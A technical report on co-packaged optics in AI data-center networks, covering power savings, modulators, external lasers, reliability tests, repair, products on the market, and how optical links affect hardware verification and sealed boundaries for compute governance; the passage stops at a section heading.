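In a switch with pluggable modules, a bit leaves the chip as an electrical signal and crosses 15 to 30 centimetres of copper to the front panel (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, 2026). The copper weakens the signal and every joint reflects part of it, so a signal processor in the module must reconstruct it before a modulator encodes it onto laser light. At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector converts the light back into an electrical signal, a second signal processor reconstructs it, and it crosses more copper to the receiving chip.

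In a CPO switch, the bit travels only tens of millimetres, to an optical engine on the same package. The signal degrades so little over this distance that the engine needs no signal processor. A laser in a separate module at the front of the switch sends steady light, which carries no data, to the engine through its own fibre. The engine imprints the bit on this light and sends it out through another fibre. Light carrying incoming data goes straight to a photodetector in the engine.

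NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss at up to 22 decibels (dB) for a pluggable link with 200 Gb/s per lane, and at about 4 dB for a co-packaged one. The share of the signal's power that gets through is:

22 dB: 10^(−2.2) ≈ 0.0063, or about 1 part in 158

4 dB: 10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.40, or 2 parts in 5

The ratio between the two is about 63. NVIDIA advertises this as "63x better signal integrity", but it only means that 63 times as much of the signal's power survives the copper, not that errors or energy use fall by the same factor. The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Lambda, a cloud company that installed the hardware, gives roughly 20 dB for the pluggable path in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, and that figure would reduce the ratio to 40.

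The shorter path saves power mainly because the link no longer needs the signal processor, which accounts for about half the power used by one common type of 800 Gb/s module. The switch chip can also use smaller, weaker transmitters. The table compares several estimates of the total power saving. Meta, which operates some of the largest AI clusters, tested a Broadcom switch and published its figures in 2025.

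| Estimate | Pluggable | Co-packaged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier figures, per interface | 30 W | 9 W | 70% |
| NVIDIA's current figures, per port | 25 W | 5 W | 80% |
| Patel and colleagues, per 800 Gb/s | 16–17 W | 4–5 W | about 73% |
| Meta, per 800 Gb/s | 15 W | 5.4 W | about 64% |

Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics would reduce the network's power by 23 percent in a large three-tier cluster, but the whole cluster's power by only 2 percent, because servers use most of the power. If the operator could also remove a tier of switches, the cluster would save about 4 percent.

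Lambda expresses the power saved by co-packaged optics as a number of additional GPUs. It gives a power draw of 3.95 kilowatts for NVIDIA's co-packaged InfiniBand switch and 7.0 kilowatts for a standard one, so 216 switches serving 10,368 GPUs would save 658 kilowatts. At 1,400 watts per GPU, that could power another 470 GPUs. But the servers, network and other equipment that support each GPU also use power. Patel and colleagues put a cluster of 200,000 such GPUs at 435 megawatts, or about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate the saving would power about 300.

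### Inside the optical engine

An optical engine combines two chips. The photonic chip contains the modulators, photodetectors and waveguides (tiny channels that guide light). The electronic chip contains the circuits that drive the modulators and amplify the signals from the photodetectors. Manufacturers can make both on one piece of silicon, but photonic parts don't shrink as transistors do, so a combined chip has to use older, slower electronics.

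TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, makes the electronic and photonic chips separately and stacks them using a process called COUPE. It bonds a 7-nanometre electronic chip directly onto a 65-nanometre photonic one, without the small balls of solder that usually connect stacked chips. The connections are shorter as a result and distort the signal less. TSMC claims that this gives more than 23 times the bandwidth per area at the same power. NVIDIA uses COUPE, Broadcom has adopted it for its newer engines, and the start-up Ayar Labs has moved to it from a competitor's process.

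There are three main types of modulator. A Mach-Zehnder modulator splits the light into two paths, uses a voltage to delay one of them slightly, and recombines them. If Δφ is the resulting difference in phase, the output is:

P_out = P_in × (1 + cos Δφ) / 2

All the light gets through, apart from losses in the material, when its two halves are in step, and the halves cancel out when they are half a wavelength apart. Voltages in between produce intermediate brightness levels. This design is fairly insensitive to temperature, but each modulator takes up about 12,000 square micrometres.

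NVIDIA uses micro-ring modulators, which take up between 25 and 225 square micrometres. A ring draws in light of one wavelength and lets the rest pass. A voltage shifts that wavelength slightly, so the ring can control how much of the laser's light continues down the waveguide. Heat also shifts the wavelength. Patel and colleagues report that a 2 °C change moves it by about 0.14 nanometres, and that a shift of 0.1 nanometres is enough to make the modulator fail. The engine sits right next to a switch chip whose heat varies with its workload, so it needs heaters and control circuits to hold each ring at the correct temperature.

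The third type, the electro-absorption modulator, becomes more or less transparent when the voltage changes. It is about the size of a large ring modulator and can tolerate a sudden change of up to 35 °C. However, the silicon-germanium version works best at a different wavelength from most data-center optics, so it usually needs a matching engine at the other end of the link.

### Fibres and external lasers

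A switch with a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s. With one fibre per lane in each direction, it needs 1,024 fibres for data, plus the fibres from the lasers. The manufacturer has to align each fibre with a waveguide to within a micrometre. In edge coupling, the fibres meet the side of the photonic chip in a single row, at most about eight per millimetre. In grating coupling, they sit above the chip, and a pattern of fine ridges bends the light down into the waveguides. Grating coupling loses more light but leaves room for several rows of fibres. NVIDIA brings the fibres in from above and describes a detachable connector that lets machines attach them in the last step of assembly.

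Each switch package also needs many engines. For NVIDIA's Ethernet switch, Patel and colleagues describe a package with 36 of them. If each attachment succeeded 99 percent of the time, the share of packages without a fault would be:

0.99³⁶ ≈ 70 percent

NVIDIA says it tests the optical engines before attaching them so that it uses only working ones. This prevents waste from bad engines, but the attachment itself can still fail.

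NVIDIA and Broadcom keep the laser outside the engine because lasers fail more often than most other parts and age faster in the heat. They use an external laser source, a replaceable module that supplies the light. Patel and colleagues expect this to remain the standard approach. Its drawback is that light is lost at each connector, in the fibre coupling and in the modulator, so the lasers have to be powerful. In one design they describe, each laser has to produce 24.5 dBm, or about 280 milliwatts. Lasers this powerful produce more heat, and the lasers and their coolers use about 70 percent of the module's power.

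One external laser can supply several lanes. NVIDIA's Ethernet switches use one laser for every four lanes, while pluggable modules use one per lane. NVIDIA bases its claim of four times fewer lasers on this difference.

### Switches on the market

NVIDIA and Broadcom are the main suppliers of CPO switches. Both had scale-out products by 2026, and Broadcom also markets its latest switch for scale-up networks.

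| Switch | Network | Capacity | Ports of 800 Gb/s, or equivalent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics Q3450-LD | InfiniBand | 115.2 Tb/s | 144 | In use at Lambda |
| NVIDIA Spectrum-X Photonics SN6810 and SN6800 | Ethernet | 102.4 and 409.6 Tb/s | 128 and 512 | In production, with shipments to selected partners |
| Broadcom TH5-Bailly | Ethernet | 51.2 Tb/s | 64 | Limited shipments |
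| Broadcom TH6-Davisson | Ethernet | 102.4 Tb/s | 128 | Samples in October 2025 |

The Quantum-X switch is liquid-cooled and has 18 removable laser modules, each supplying eight ports. Lambda (2026) announced in March that it would use these switches in a cluster of more than 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs. Converge Digest's *Lambda Evaluates NVIDIA Quantum-X Photonics CPO Switch* (2026), published on 1 June, described the work as an evaluation, and Lambda wrote that it was installing engineering samples. Lambda said in a separate announcement that the switches connect more than 10,000 GPUs at its Quebec campus. NVIDIA calls this the first large-scale CPO deployment and says it is running real workloads. Both companies have an interest in the product's success, and neither has published failure rates for the site.

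Even in a cluster like this, CPO leaves some pluggable transceivers in place. NVIDIA shows the Quantum-X switch connected to GB300 racks that still use them. A full two-tier network with one 800 Gb/s port per GPU has two links per GPU, one from the server to a leaf switch and one from the leaf to a spine switch. Three of the four link ends are on switches and one is on a server, so a quarter would still have pluggable transceivers.

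NVIDIA had planned to release its Spectrum-X Photonics switches in the second half of 2026. Fibres inside the SN6800's case connect its four switch chips to its 512 ports. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers* lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and others as early adopters. "Full production" may still mean a small number of switches. The research firm TrendForce reported in July 2026 that NVIDIA had begun shipping to selected partners, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce also warned that engine yields and packaging capacity could limit growth. In January, Patel and colleagues had forecast that NVIDIA would ship 10,000 to 15,000 CPO switches that year.

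Broadcom started earlier. Micas Networks, which builds switches around Broadcom's Bailly, began volume production in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Micas Hits 4 Million Link Flap-Free Hours in Testing* (2025). The status of the newer Davisson is less clear. Broadcom (2025) announced in October that Davisson was "now shipping", but said in the same press release that it was sending samples to early customers. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026) reported production volumes for the Tomahawk 6 chip family in March, but that family also includes versions without co-packaged optics. In July, TrendForce mentioned shipments only of Bailly.

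### What Meta's tests found

NVIDIA claims in some documents that its co-packaged optics are 10 times as reliable as pluggable transceivers, and in others 15 times. Nobody outside the company seems to have published comparable results for its switches. The best outside evidence comes from Meta's tests of Broadcom's Bailly switch. Broadcom took part in the study, but Meta is a potential customer and has good reason to look for problems.

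Meta ran 15 Bailly switches in a laboratory, at high temperatures for at least part of the time. It counted each 400 Gb/s of capacity as one port, so a Bailly has 128. In the first million port-hours, Meta found no failures and no errors that the link couldn't correct. It later extended the test to 15 million port-hours and reported an average of 2.6 million hours between failures. For comparable pluggable modules, the average was between 500,000 and 1 million hours, and about 550,000 across Meta's data centers. Converge Digest's *PECC Summit* (2025) reports an improvement of about fivefold.

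These numbers sound larger than they are. Patel and colleagues point out that 15 million port-hours is less than a year of testing:

15,000,000 / (15 × 128) ≈ 7,812 hours ≈ 325 days

An average of 2.6 million hours also implies only about six failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average is about 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. Even the lower value is twice the 550,000 hours for pluggable modules, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

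The reports also seem inconsistent about failures that technicians couldn't repair on site. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, said there were none in 15 million port-hours (about 1,700 port-years), while Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06 percent. A single failure in that time would be a rate of just under 0.06 percent per year, so the published figure may be an upper limit rather than a rate Meta observed.

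By March 2026, Meta had collected more than 50 million device-hours in a second phase of testing, according to Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026). Early results again favoured CPO, but Alduino said Meta needed longer-term data. He has also argued that the number of interrupted links matters more than the number of broken parts, because firmware and control software can interrupt a link when no hardware has failed. Pluggable modules have many faults of this kind. Patel and colleagues report that suppliers find nothing wrong with 80 percent of the modules customers return after a link failure.

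Laboratory results may not carry over to data centers, where temperatures vary and dust gets into connectors. Bailly also runs at 100 Gb/s per lane, half the rate of the newer switches, and uses a different type of optics. The tests are good evidence that CPO can be more reliable than pluggable modules, but they don't support the specific improvement factors that NVIDIA advertises.

### Repairing a co-packaged switch

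Technicians can replace a faulty pluggable module in seconds. With CPO, the repair depends heavily on which part has failed.

| Failed part | Repair | Ports affected |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Swap the external module at the front | Up to eight ports of 800 Gb/s on the Quantum-X switch |
| Fibre outside the switch | Clean or replace the cable | Those on the cable |
| Fibre inside the switch | Open the case, or remove the switch | At first, those on the fibre; during the repair, probably all |
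| Optical engine | Usually remove the switch | At first, two ports of 800 Gb/s for a 1.6 Tb/s engine or eight for a 6.4 Tb/s engine; during the repair, all |
| Switch chip | Replace the switch | All |

Lambda writes that everything in the Quantum-X switch's optical path except the lasers is inside the sealed package. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* notes that technicians may have to pull out an unreliable CPO switch and work inside it. Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) describes the optical assemblies on the Quantum-X package as detachable, so a repair workshop might be able to save the expensive switch chip. This doesn't mean that a technician can swap an optical engine in the data hall.

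A rare failure can therefore cause more downtime than several common ones. Suppose a faulty pluggable module takes one port out of service for an hour, while a faulty engine takes a 64-port switch out of service for a day. The engine failure loses 64 × 24 = 1,536 port-hours, so engine failures would have to be about 1,500 times rarer than module failures to cause the same total loss. Operators can reduce this loss by keeping spare switches or by leaving a few dead ports unused until the next scheduled maintenance. Laser failures are more common, but they don't cause such long outages because the laser modules are easy to replace.

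*3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) describes the change as a shift from link or module failures to package or system failures. Designers can respond by building in spares. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* projects fewer than 10 failures per billion hours for a whole link if the engines use arrays of small surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) and 15 percent of the channels are spares. Meta's 2.6 million hours between failures corresponds to about 385 per billion hours. However, the lower figure is projected for the link's lasers, not measured on a complete switch.

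### Scale-up switches and accelerators

Optics could make a bigger difference to scale-up networks, which carry far more data over distances that copper can barely cover. CableLabs (2026) puts the reach of passive copper at about one metre at 200 Gb/s per lane, and Patel and colleagues put it at two metres at best. A scale-up group that depends on copper must therefore fit in one or two racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix avoids this limit by using pluggable transceivers, but they contribute to its high power use.

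A GPU in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation sends 14.4 Tb/s over NVLink, which would take nine such transceivers at 1.6 Tb/s each. At NVIDIA's figure of 25 watts per port, the nine at the GPU's end and the nine at the switch end would together use roughly 450 watts. With CPO, at 5 watts per port, the total would be about 90 watts. For a group of 576 GPUs, the difference would be about 207 kilowatts.

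NVIDIA plans to introduce optics in stages. In its Vera Rubin generation, copper still connects the 72 GPUs inside each rack. According to Counterpoint Research, a version of the NVLink switch with co-packaged optics will connect eight racks into a group of 576 GPUs, called NVL576. NVIDIA used the same name in 2025 for a single copper rack with 144 GPU packages, each containing four chips. Eight racks of 144 packages would form a later group of 1,152 packages. The optics are on the scale-up switches, so the GPUs still send electrical signals.

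Optics on the GPU package would follow with the Feynman generation, which NVIDIA plans to launch in 2028. Counterpoint Research expects the first versions to use external lasers because these lasers are easier to repair. NVIDIA also helped found the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) agreement, launched in March 2026, which sets common specifications for optical engines, their packaging and the wavelengths they use. The common specifications could let NVIDIA buy engines from several suppliers while keeping NVLink, which runs over them, proprietary.

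Ayar Labs makes optical engines for accelerators and switches. Ayar Labs and MediaTek (2026) announced in December that they had completed the designs of several engines and sent them for manufacture on TSMC's COUPE process. Some of the designs follow the OCI specifications. The companies call this a step towards the first chips for customers to evaluate, so the engines are still far from being in use.

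Lightmatter, another start-up, showed more complete hardware at an industry summit in October 2026, where it presented a switch tray and an accelerator tray with co-packaged optics (Lightmatter, 2026). The switch combines eight engines of 25.6 Tb/s each, more than 200 Tb/s in total, in a case a quarter the height of existing 100 Tb/s switches. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *Lightmatter攜台廠OCP秀200Tbps交換器 CPO拚2029年大出貨* (2026), describes the system as a proof of concept. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nick Harris, expects samples and small shipments of co-packaged optics in 2027 and large volumes from late 2028 to 2029.

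Celestial AI, which the chip company Marvell agreed to buy in December 2025, instead places the optical parts in the interposer, a layer of silicon underneath the accelerator, so data doesn't have to travel to the edge of the chip first. It uses electro-absorption modulators because they can withstand the heat there. Celestial AI estimated that its sales could reach an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of 2028, and the analysts Patel and colleagues forecast that most of this will come from Amazon's Trainium 4 accelerators. Marvell also has its own 6.4 Tb/s engine, but in January 2026 Patel and colleagues knew of no production system that would use it soon.

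TSMC's packaging will affect the timing of many of these plans. The first COUPE engines sit on the package substrate, the board that carries the chips. TSMC wants to move them onto the interposer, where denser wiring could allow up to 12.8 Tb/s per engine. But interposers are expensive, and they would have to be much larger to fit the engines. Patel and colleagues consider this move much further off than reliable engines on the substrate.

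### The case for pluggable and intermediate designs

Besides being easy to repair, pluggable modules follow common standards, so customers can buy them from many suppliers and negotiate lower prices. With CPO, the switch maker sells the optics too. Patel and colleagues estimate that the engines and lasers for a Quantum-X switch cost $35,000 to $40,000, compared with $72,000 for equivalent pluggable modules. If the switch maker adds a typical margin, though, the buyer could pay $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics. They also estimate that a CPO network would reduce the total cost of a cluster by about 3 percent, or up to 7 percent if the operator could also remove a tier of switches.

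Network software has also weakened the reliability argument for CPO. The clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe already tolerate failed links between switches. In one incident, a switch stopped forwarding packets, and rebooting it later had no effect on the training job. The transceivers on the servers' network cards remain a weak point, but current CPO switches don't replace them. An operator with such a network would therefore gain relatively little reliability from CPO switches.

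Several intermediate designs keep some of the advantages of removable modules:

- **Linear pluggable optics** are the removable modules without a signal processor. Patel and colleagues estimate that they would reduce the network's power by 16 percent, compared with 23 percent for CPO. Counterpoint Research reports that NVIDIA will use them on the network cards of its Vera Rubin systems.
- **Near-packaged optics** put the engine on a separate board right next to the chip, often in a socket. The electrical path is slightly longer than with CPO, but technicians can remove the engine. Lightmatter plans to ship its version in 2027, before its co-packaged products. Huawei has also announced a supernode that uses near-packaged optics.
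- **Co-packaged copper** connects well-insulated copper cables directly to the chip's package. Signals avoid the circuit board, where they lose much of their strength, but still can't travel far. Patel and colleagues consider this attractive for links within a rack.

NVIDIA also plans to keep pluggable modules as an option. In October 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that it and NVIDIA planned to develop an open specification for pluggable modules at 400 Gb/s per lane, twice today's rate. Cisco gave easy servicing and customer choice as reasons.

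For scale-out switches, the choice between CPO and pluggable modules will probably depend on repair costs and prices, because pluggable modules still work well at current speeds. Patel and colleagues find that the engines in NVIDIA's Ethernet switches don't fit more bandwidth along the chip's edge than a pluggable design. CPO would become more attractive if electrical signals at 400 Gb/s per lane couldn't reach the front panel reliably. Good long-term results at Lambda or Meta could also lead other operators to adopt it.

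For scale-up networks, the number of accelerators in the group matters more. Alduino said that groups of more than 144 accelerators strain the limits of copper, and that groups of more than 256 will probably need optics. Near-packaged engines could still meet much of the demand for optics. Supply shortages may delay both near-packaged and co-packaged optics. Harris reports shortages of lasers and fibre, and expects optical scale-up networks to need 10 to 100 times as much fibre as scale-out networks.

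## Whether co-packaged optics move the boundary to the package

Whether an accelerator's package is enough as a sealed boundary depends on what the boundary is for. The package seems like the natural place for one if the accelerator sends its data out only as light, because the package is small, the manufacturer closes it at the factory, and no fast signals cross a circuit board where someone could attach a probe.

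A boundary can protect the circuits that enforce the rules and secrets such as keys and model weights. It can also contain a cluster, so that the operator can't join more chips than the rules allow, and give the verifier a place to observe traffic. Co-packaged optics bring protection closer to the package, but only if the optics are on the accelerator itself. They make containment harder because optical signals travel much further than electrical ones. They also move some traffic from copper to fibre, where a verifier can observe it more easily, though only outside the package.

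### Four layouts

A buyer can't tell from the term "co-packaged optics" where an accelerator's data turns into light. The table traces the data from the accelerator to another rack. The "last electrical point" is the last place where the data is electrical before a fibre carries it out of the rack.

| Layout | Last electrical point | Where a limit or key can act | Where a tap fits | What a seal must enclose |
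|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluggable optics throughout | Transceiver socket at the edge of the server | Network card, switches, or an accelerator with its own encryption | Single-mode fibre outside the server | Server or rack, with its network cards and sockets |
| Optics on scale-out switches | The same socket on the server | The same places | Fibre between server and switch | Server or rack; also the switch, if the verifier relies on its settings |
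| Optics on scale-up switches | Package of the scale-up switch | Accelerator or scale-up switch; network card for scale-out traffic only | Fibre between racks, but not the copper inside them | Whole rack, with its scale-up switches and network cards |
| Accelerator optical I/O | Inside the accelerator package | Accelerator package, or the device at the far end | Fibre that leaves the package | Package, and anything else that can send it data or commands |

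Co-packaged optics on scale-out switches, the version suppliers were shipping in late 2026, change little for a verifier because the switch isn't the governed chip. The accelerator's data still leaves its package over copper and passes through a network card and a transceiver socket.

When scale-up switches have optics, data crosses copper inside the rack and is converted to light at the switch. NVIDIA's NVL576 will join eight racks this way. Counterpoint Research reports that the cables between these racks are passive fibres that plug into sockets. The operator therefore still has removable connectors, even without removable transceivers.

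Fast links leave the AI chip as light only in the accelerator optical I/O layout, and real systems will probably combine that layout with others. NVIDIA describes both copper and co-packaged optics for the scale-up network of its Feynman generation. Counterpoint Research expects Feynman GPUs to use a separate network card for scale-out traffic, as today's GPUs do. A verifier should therefore apply the table to each network separately.

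### The case for the package

In a server with pluggable optics, an intruder who opens the case can find outgoing data on board traces, connector pins and the network card. With accelerator optical I/O, those links no longer cross the board as electrical signals, so the intruder would have to tamper with the fibres or break into the package. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on a chip would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, which can cut into tiny structures. They add that a manufacturer could install a chip-sized enclosure early in the supply chain. An inspector can seal a rack only after assembly, when many people have already handled its parts.

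Co-packaged optics also mean that the link's key identifies the accelerator itself. A key in a network card can't prove which accelerator is behind the card, but an optical link from the package has no card in between, so the key has to be in the package.

Small enclosures also make repairs simpler. Suppose each accelerator has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. The chance that a sealed rack of 72 has at least one failure in that month is:

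1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52 percent

When a chip fails inside a sealed rack, a technician has to open the rack or leave the chip unused. If the boundary is the package, the technician can replace the whole sealed unit. Petrie and Aarne also point out that an attacker who defeats a large enclosure gains access to every accelerator inside it.

However, on links that bypass the network card, the verifier can't add an independent rule-checking processor at the card, so the chip maker has to build the checks into the chip. Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off. They think security features on the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but operators might have to replace chips that lack them.

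### What still crosses the edge of the package

A package needs power, instructions and a way to load data, and optical links to other accelerators don't remove any of these connections.

If only a chip's optical links were guarded, the chip could still take part in a large training run through its connection to the host, the server's main processor. Petrie and Aarne give 128 GB/s for an H100's PCIe connection, which links it to the host, and 900 GB/s for NVLink. If both figures count traffic in both directions, PCIe carries 64 GB/s each way, and the 1.34-terabyte gradient in the earlier example would cross it in about 21 seconds, which is fast enough to matter for training.

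Commands arrive by the same route. NVIDIA's GPUs contain a management processor that communicates with driver software on the host. According to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote, this processor can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, so its firmware needs as much protection as the optical links. A disturbance in the supply voltage can also make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware. A secure package would therefore need sensors for voltage disturbances as well as for drilling.

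The enclosure also has to let heat out, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. Petrie and Aarne describe two options: a very thin, heat-conducting layer between the chip and its cooler, or a larger enclosure around both. Fibres need openings as well. The first version of the Optical Compute Interconnect (OCI) specification carries 200 Gb/s in each direction on one fibre, according to OCI MSA's *Optical Scale-up Consortium Established to Create an Open Specification for AI Infrastructure*, an announcement by the group behind it. A GPU with the NVLink bandwidth of the Vera Rubin generation would need:

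14,400 Gb/s / 200 Gb/s = 72 fibres

It would also need fibres to bring in light from the lasers.

Later designs might send even more data across this edge. A white paper from the Open Compute Project (2024), an industry group that shares hardware designs, notes that accelerators could use optical links for memory as well as for networks. Today's leading AI chips have their fastest memory inside the package. If some of that memory moved to the other end of a fibre, model weights and intermediate results would cross the boundary constantly. The timing is hard to predict. Many firms expected to need optics once an accelerator's connections reached about 10 Tb/s, according to the white paper, but Vera Rubin has passed that rate with copper.

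Converting data to light doesn't keep it secret, because a verifier or anyone else who reaches the fibre can copy the traffic with a simple glass splitter. The data is safe in transit only if the chip encrypts it first. nacicankaya notes that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips don't encrypt their links to other accelerators, and that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks.

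A package also cannot detect where its fibre leads. The far end could be an approved GPU in the same rack or an unregistered chip in another hall. OCI makes this problem more pressing because its founders want accelerators and switches from different suppliers to work together over a common type of optical link. The specification also allows pluggable, on-board and co-packaged optics. This is good for competition, but the optical hardware will do less to restrict which devices an operator can connect. The chip therefore has to authenticate the device at the far end and reject its data if it fails the check.

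The chip could also time the reply. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel through 500 metres of fibre and back, so a valid reply within 1 microsecond would show that the partner holding the key is at most 100 metres away. This is an inference from the speed of light in fibre, and the check would work only if the partner's processing were extremely fast and predictable.

### Security research on photonic chips

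No one seems to have published a security test of a co-packaged optics product, though researchers have studied parts of the problem.

*Security of Electrical, Optical and Wireless On-Chip Interconnects* (2023), a survey of networks inside chips, covers attacks in which a hidden malicious circuit in an optical component copies or alters data. In one threat model, only the sender and receiver are trustworthy. Links between packages differ from networks inside chips, but they raise a similar concern because the optical engine and the accelerator may come from different suppliers. The accelerator's own chip should therefore encrypt the data before it reaches the engine.

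*SerIOS* (2023) proposes monitoring optical power at a channel's output to detect disturbances. It also generates keys from small manufacturing variations. A 90/10 splitter with its usual losses reduces the light on the live link by about 16 percent, so such monitoring could plausibly detect one. Dirty connectors would cause false alarms, and the baseline would have to include the verifier's own taps.

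Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2026) address the threat of counterfeit parts in *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting*. They etch patterns of tiny pillars into areas of a photonic chip that normally contain only filler. Each pattern reflects particular colours, which an inspector could compare with a database. On fabricated samples, the reflected wavelengths were within about 5 to 10 nanometres of the predictions.

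The evidence that every chip would have a unique fingerprint is weaker. Biswas and colleagues report that the patterns were reproducible across chips from the same wafer, which helps an inspector recognise a design but not tell two copies apart. They also report that in simulations of more than 100 patterns, any two peaks were over 20 nanometres apart. But only about 30 peaks with that spacing fit in the range they used, 400 to 1,000 nanometres, so wavelength alone could not distinguish all the patterns. An inspector would also need a clear view of the photonic chip, but in TSMC's process an electronic chip sits on top of it.

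Small security modules are the closest tested precedent for a sealed package. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any. They doubt that even the best current enclosures would stop a state. Designers would also have to adapt these enclosures to an accelerator's shape and heat.

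### How copper's short reach has contained clusters

Copper cables have limited the size of scale-up groups without any rule requiring a limit. An assumed floor plan gives a rough idea of how much. Racks are 0.6 metres wide and stand side by side in rows, with 2.4 metres from the front of one row to the front of the next. The scale-up switches are in a central rack, and cables run along the rows or at right angles to them.

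Patel and colleagues consider 2 metres the longest possible length for a copper cable at 200 Gb/s per lane. If a cable of that length uses half a metre inside each of the two racks it connects, one metre is left to run between them. From a central rack, that reaches the next rack on either side, 0.6 metres away, but not the one after that, at 1.2 metres, so three racks are within reach, including the central one.

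A fibre has to go up to an overhead tray and down again, which might use 10 metres at each end. With 500 metres, the length that IEEE 802, the committee behind the Ethernet standards, assumes for one type of single-mode link, 480 metres remain. Because the fibres follow the rows and aisles, the area within reach is a diamond:

2 × 480² = 460,800 square metres

Each rack takes up 0.6 × 2.4 = 1.44 square metres, so the diamond has room for 320,000 racks.

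| Cable | Left for the distance between racks | Racks within reach | GPUs at 72 per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, 2 m | 1 m | 3 | 216 |
| Fibre, 100 m | 80 m | about 8,900 | about 640,000 |
| Fibre, 500 m | 480 m | 320,000 | about 23 million |

These are upper limits, since walls, cooling equipment and power supplies take up space in a real hall. Copper might also reach somewhat further. Converge Digest's *Optical Compute Interconnect v1.0 Brings NRZ + DWDM to AI Scale-Up* (2026) gives a limit of under 4 metres for UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, which would put about ten racks in one row within reach. According to the same article, most OCI links are expected to be shorter than 100 metres, although the specification supports about 500. Even 100 metres would be more than enough for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which would fill about 2,800 racks on this plan, all of which could be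 connected to the centre by 65-metre fibres.

NVIDIA has so far dealt with the limit mainly by fitting more chips into the same distance. TBR's *From Ecosystem to Execution, NVIDIA Shapes How AI Is Built and Run* describes a new rack, Kyber, that holds its compute trays vertically to shorten the path to its central wiring. The rack connects 144 GPUs, according to The Decoder. SemiAnalysis reports that two larger groups, the NVL576 and the NVL1152, will be the first to use co-packaged optics for scale-up. Counterpoint Research estimates that later all-optical groups will contain 2,304 GPUs.

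Once distance no longer matters, the main limits are the number of switch ports and their cost. A switch with 512 ports of 200 Gb/s can connect 512 GPUs directly. At Vera Rubin speed, each GPU has 72 links of 200 Gb/s, so the whole group would need 72 switches. Adding a second tier raises the maximum to 131,072 GPUs, based on the formulas for leaf-spine networks, but requires 72 × 768 = 55,296 switches, three times as many per GPU. The price would discourage most operators, but a government determined to build a large scale-up group could pay it.

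In NVIDIA's earlier systems, a seal around one rack enclosed the whole scale-up group, but a seal around one rack of an NVL1152 would enclose only an eighth of it. At the H100 training rate used in the earlier calculations, 1,152 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than four times what DeepSeek-V3 required, and newer chips are much faster. Moving the boundary to the package doesn't solve this, because a seal around one chip doesn't limit how many others it works with. The verifier has to either use authentication to restrict which other chips it can work with or enclose the fibres that connect the group.

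### Tapping optical scale-up links

Optics could give a verifier passive access to scale-up traffic that now runs over copper, where a glass splitter doesn't work. In an NVL576, that access would cover only the traffic between racks. If the accelerators had optical links, it could cover all scale-up traffic that leaves their packages.

OCI sends traffic in both directions through one fibre, as Google's TPU pods do, but uses different wavelengths for each direction (1,308 to 1,315 nanometres one way and 1,327 to 1,335 the other). A filter on the monitor's branch could therefore separate the directions without taking more light from the live link.

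OCI also uses two levels of brightness instead of four. With four levels, the gap between neighbouring levels is only a third of the full range, so a receiver for two levels should in principle manage with a third of the light:

10 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 4.8 dB

OCI links send about 53 billion pulses per second on each wavelength, close to the slower of the two rates in the earlier tap calculations. nacicankaya expected co-packaged links to use the faster rate and to be harder to tap. OCI links might be easier to tap than that if each wavelength starts with as much light as a lane in today's pluggable modules.

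The live link's budget could still be too tight. A standard for co-packaged modules from OIF, an industry forum for optical networking, includes a mode based on the 400G-DR4 link type, and 400G-DR4 links had only half a decibel to spare with a 90/10 splitter. Shortening a link from 500 to 20 metres saves only about 0.2 dB, while the splitter and its splices introduce up to 0.76 dB of loss.

With pluggable optics, the operator can replace a weak transceiver or switch from multimode to single-mode modules. A co-packaged engine is fixed in the package, so if a link fails after someone adds a tap, the operator might have to replace a whole switch or accelerator. In some designs, a stronger external laser could make up for the tap's loss. Compensating for 0.76 dB takes 19 percent more light, which would raise the 280-milliwatt laser described earlier to about 335 milliwatts and increase its heat.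 It is safer to install splitters before the operator accepts the equipment, so that weak links show up while the supplier still has to replace them.

The number of fibres is another obstacle. A rack of 72 GPUs with 72 fibres each has 5,184 fibres. Covering them would take 21 optical selectors that handle 256 fibres each, which would cost $210,000 to $315,000 at nacicankaya's prices. If each GPU cost as much as in nacicankaya's 256-GPU unit, the 72 GPUs would cost about $3.4 million, and the selectors alone would add 6 to 9 percent, above nacicankaya's upper limit of 5 percent for a practical tap system. Newer racks cost more, which would lower this percentage, but monitoring scale-up traffic would still be far more expensive than monitoring the edge of the data center.

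Encryption inside the package can also make the copied traffic unreadable, so the two sides need to agree on access to the traffic before the manufacturer finalizes the design.

### External lasers as a possible control point

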